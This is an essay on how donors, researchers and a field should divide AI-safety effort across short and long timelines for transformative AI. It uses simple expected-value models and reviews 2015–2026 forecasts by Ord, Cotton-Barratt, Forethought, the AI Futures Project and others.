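If p is the chance that time is short, the emergency plan is worth 1 + 9p points, the slow plan 6 − 5p, and the flexible plan 5 + p. If the donor can choose only between the first two, the emergency plan is better when p is above 5/14, or about 36%. The threshold is below half because choosing the wrong plan loses nine points if time is short but only five if it is long.

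With all three available, the flexible plan is best whenever p is between 1/6 and 1/2. Two advisers who argue over whether the chance is slightly above or below 36% would therefore both recommend the wrong plan. The flexible plan is a robust strategy, meaning one that does acceptably well across many scenarios. Each timeline has a better plan, so the flexible plan is best only because the donor doesn't know which timeline is true.

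Suppose one expert puts the probability of a very short timeline at 10% and recommends the slow plan, while another puts it at 60% and recommends the emergency plan. A donor who trusts them equally should use the average, 35%, and choose the flexible plan, even though neither expert recommended it.

The 26-week scenario fixes the deadline, which sets p, the probability that time is short, to 1. At that value the emergency plan beats the flexible one by 10 to 6, but anyone who applies this result directly to real life has assumed, without noticing, that time is certain to be short. The scenario can help a planner estimate how well each plan works if time is short, but she needs other evidence to estimate p and how well each plan works if time is longer.

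### Why the short end might deserve extra effort

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that people who want to reduce existential risk should do more over the next decade to set a direction and build up their field, and leave more of the direct work for later. But Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that only people already working on the problem can do anything about AI that comes soon, while many others will be able to work on AI that comes late.

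He compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving "later", in the five decades or so after that. In his first model, the value of a little extra work on the soon case, divided by its value on the later case, is

relative chance × relative foresight × relative crowding.

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess the figures. Their median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case, and that the later case would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplied together, these guesses make extra work on the soon case about 3.3 times as valuable, even though that case was much less likely.

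Crowding matters this much because Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. An extra researcher then does only a tenth as much good on a problem that gets ten times the work.

His second model assumes that work done now attracts more people later, and it instead makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. The guesses also varied a lot, with those for crowding ranging from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, even the first model favours the later case.

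He used "soon" to mean by 2035, which many people now consider a medium timeline. So the report gives some support to planning for the years before 2035, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to focus on 2027 or 2034.

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay about planning under uncertainty. A reader who agreed with much of it replied that most people should still concentrate on the next few years. They put the chance of AI fully automating AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The reader also thought work on short timelines had more leverage, because the danger is greater and fewer people are working on it. The world will have changed less, which is the advantage Holden Karnofsky wanted from nearcasting. Work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at long ones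 helps less if AI comes early.

Much of the disagreement may depend on that last claim. The emergency plan in the table is worth only 1 if time is long. If it were worth 4, it would beat both other plans whenever p was above 20%. Another reader doubted that such work does so little harm on long timelines, because AI companies use the belief that AI is coming soon to justify rushing to build it first. A plan that encouraged this could be worth less than nothing if time were long.

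### 2027, 2035 or 2045?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, a leading American company probably builds it, progress then speeds up abruptly, and no binding international agreement is in place. If it arrives by 2035, governments have had years to get used to AI, and China may be ahead. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and people working on AI safety have had almost two decades longer to learn and recruit than in the 2027 case.

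The usual argument for 2027 counts only how much a person could reduce the risk of AI taking over. The note multiplies that reduction by how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people seize power afterwards, or if a war or an engineered pandemic follows. Each of the note's two authors estimated the chance of avoiding several such failures, given no takeover:

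| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Second author | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both rate 2035 highest, 29% and 54% above 2027. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 case only if she could cut the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can plan around the shortest timelines, since few people would be able to do the work in time. For donors, it leans towards planning for 2035, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects and untrained staff by the end of 2027. Later on, donors might also be able to pay for almost any number of controllable AI systems to do research. For people trying to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover, such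 as by guarding against coups, it tentatively favours 2045. Their work matters only if AI doesn't take over, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later.

The figures are uncertain. The second author gives the future about a fifth of the value that the first does for 2027. The first author admits that several of the underlying probabilities are guesses without a detailed explanation, and the second is especially unsure about one. The low value for 2045 depends heavily on their belief that China would be more likely to lead by then and that a Chinese victory would concentrate power more. The first author's four printed probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, though this doesn't change the order of the three dates. Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. It is more confident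 in the general point that a person's leverage depends on how other problems turn out.

Leverage also changes as a date approaches. Forethought believed that work on preventing a takeover probably had the most leverage if AI was two to ten years away. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when the note came out, but by December 2026 it was only 13 months away, which left too little time for anyone who first needed a year's training.

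### A range instead of a date

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord objects to taking sides between short and long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but he sees roughly a one-in-ten chance that it arrives within three years and the same chance that it takes more than 100 years. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

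Ord thinks other people's estimates should cover a wide range too. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and a narrow estimate implies that almost everyone on the other side is wrong. The forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord's best example is Kokotajlo. In the distribution Ord cites, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

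Ord divides that distribution by American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that AI reaches this level before the current term ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for all later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

With the invented values in the donor's table, the two men would choose different plans. If "short" means the current term, Ord's chance is roughly 10%, which favours the slow plan, and Kokotajlo's 28% favours the flexible one. (Their definitions of the AI differ somewhat, so this is only a rough comparison.)

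Ord thinks officials tend to misuse such a wide range of dates in two ways. Some will choose whichever date suits them, because the experts can't rule it out. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting within a year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait until the experts agree, but the experts probably won't agree until events have begun and it is too late for most useful actions.

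A late arrival also changes which plans make sense. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that the next nine years could bring different leading companies, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or double-digit unemployment. A plan tailored to today's companies and officials could be nearly useless by 2035, even if it would be excellent for 2028. He therefore favors staying open to proposals that couldn't work now, such as strict regulation that only a much more worried public would support.

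### Eight months of new forecasts

Many forecasters moved to earlier dates in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In the project's August update, his colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that one would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The group's model had produced roughly 70% and 90%, which Halstead lowered because he thought they were too confident.

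A much larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather do its research with the AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

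The biggest reason was a report by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland and colleagues, this implies that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%.

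This should make planners take 2027 more seriously, but it is also a reason to keep the range wide, because a forecast that missed so badly in one direction could miss in the other. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall rate between 1.3 and three times the historical one, and at the low end there would be much less to explain. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

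Other people's forecasts have also shortened. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. Inc. Russia reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

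Recent experience gives these changes some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that most, including his own, were too slow. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had scored 94%. But Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. A planner who needs to know when AI will change the world, as in Ord's definition, should give test scores less weight than one who only needs to know when AI will solve hard maths problems.

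Published estimates still vary very widely, partly because people are forecasting different things. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) contrasts an investor's annual report, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters who use a demanding definition.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
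| Kokotajlo, as cited by Ord in March | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| LEAP panel, April–May | AI better than a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |
| Hassabis, October | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

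People also disagree when they answer the same question. In October, Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

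The November figures assume that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose. Suppose the donor accepts the highest figure, a 65% chance of AI before 2028, which would favour the emergency plan. If she also sees a one-in-three chance of a deliberate slowdown that pushes AI past that date, her p falls to about 43%, and the flexible plan is best again.

### One person and a whole field

A field can prepare for several timelines at once, but that isn't always an advantage. If the donor divided her money equally between the emergency and slow plans, and each then did half as much good, she would get 5.5 if time was short and 3.5 if it was long. The flexible plan does better in both cases.

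Dividing the effort makes more sense when each extra person on a problem adds less than the one before, as Cotton-Barratt assumed. Suppose a field has 100 people, there is a 30% chance that timelines are short, and success matters equally in both cases. Under his assumption, the best division is 30 people on short timelines and 70 on long ones. If 60 are already working on short timelines, the next person to join would do 3.5 times as much good working on long ones as on short ones.

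That result doesn't count people who will join later. If timelines are long and another 400 people will eventually work on the problem, the next person does about three times as much good on short timelines. So besides the forecast, she needs to know what her colleagues are doing now and how many successors they are likely to have.

Ord thinks governments, universities and most other organisations should do more to prepare for AI that comes early. He suspects that people already working on AI risk are betting on it, not just preparing for it, though he admits that he can't see everything they do. One reader argued that even these people should do more to prepare. The reader saw plenty of technical safety work but too little effort to gain more time, and said that hardly anyone studying AI's other problems had asked how to solve them on a short timeline.

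One person can rarely divide her effort across timelines as a field can, because half a doctorate isn't worth half as much as a whole one. She can specialise in one timeline if other people cover the others. A field could have its most experienced researchers prepare for 2027 while donors build institutions for 2035 and students train for later dates. It would make little sense for all of them to change jobs each time a new forecast came out.

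### After the date passes

Acting on a deadline that turns out to be false can damage people's credibility. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if work on early AI became too prominent and sounded too confident, it would look silly when AI didn't arrive, and that this might make it harder to get attention for AI arriving later, which was more likely. Ord expects some of this in 2027. Many news outlets treated *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, and he thinks most people believe they can start complaining that nothing has happened once a named year arrives. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which may work well until the predicted date passes.

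In the donor's example, suppose that a false alarm would make officials ignore the next warning, lowering the emergency plan's value on a long timeline from 1 to −3. The emergency plan would then beat the flexible plan only if p were above two-thirds, instead of one-half.

People can avoid some of that harm, because much of it comes from what they announce. A company can install better monitoring this year without telling anyone that the world will change in 2027. A forecaster who gives a 35% chance of AI before 2028 is saying from the start that it probably won't arrive by then, although some newspapers will still report only the year.

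People may also abandon projects that would have been worth finishing. Ord once thought there wasn't enough time left to write another book about catastrophic risk, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now considers this a mistake. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had without that risk. Even someone who puts the chance at 50% should write the book if, without that risk, it would do more than twice as much good as the best quick alternative.

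He guesses that when someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once timelines are considered. His examples are Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that has attracted more than 10,000 members, and AI governance, which grew from an idea he didn't understand ten years ago into a field with hundreds of practitioners. But he chose these examples knowing that they had succeeded, and many projects of that length fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

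Some long projects are also hard to restart. If universities stopped training AI safety researchers in 2027 and transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2032, there would be few people with five years' experience to hire, however much money was available. Someone who leaves a doctorate for emergency work could ask her university to hold her place for two years. She would give up very little by doing so, and she could go back if 2028 turned out to be an ordinary year.
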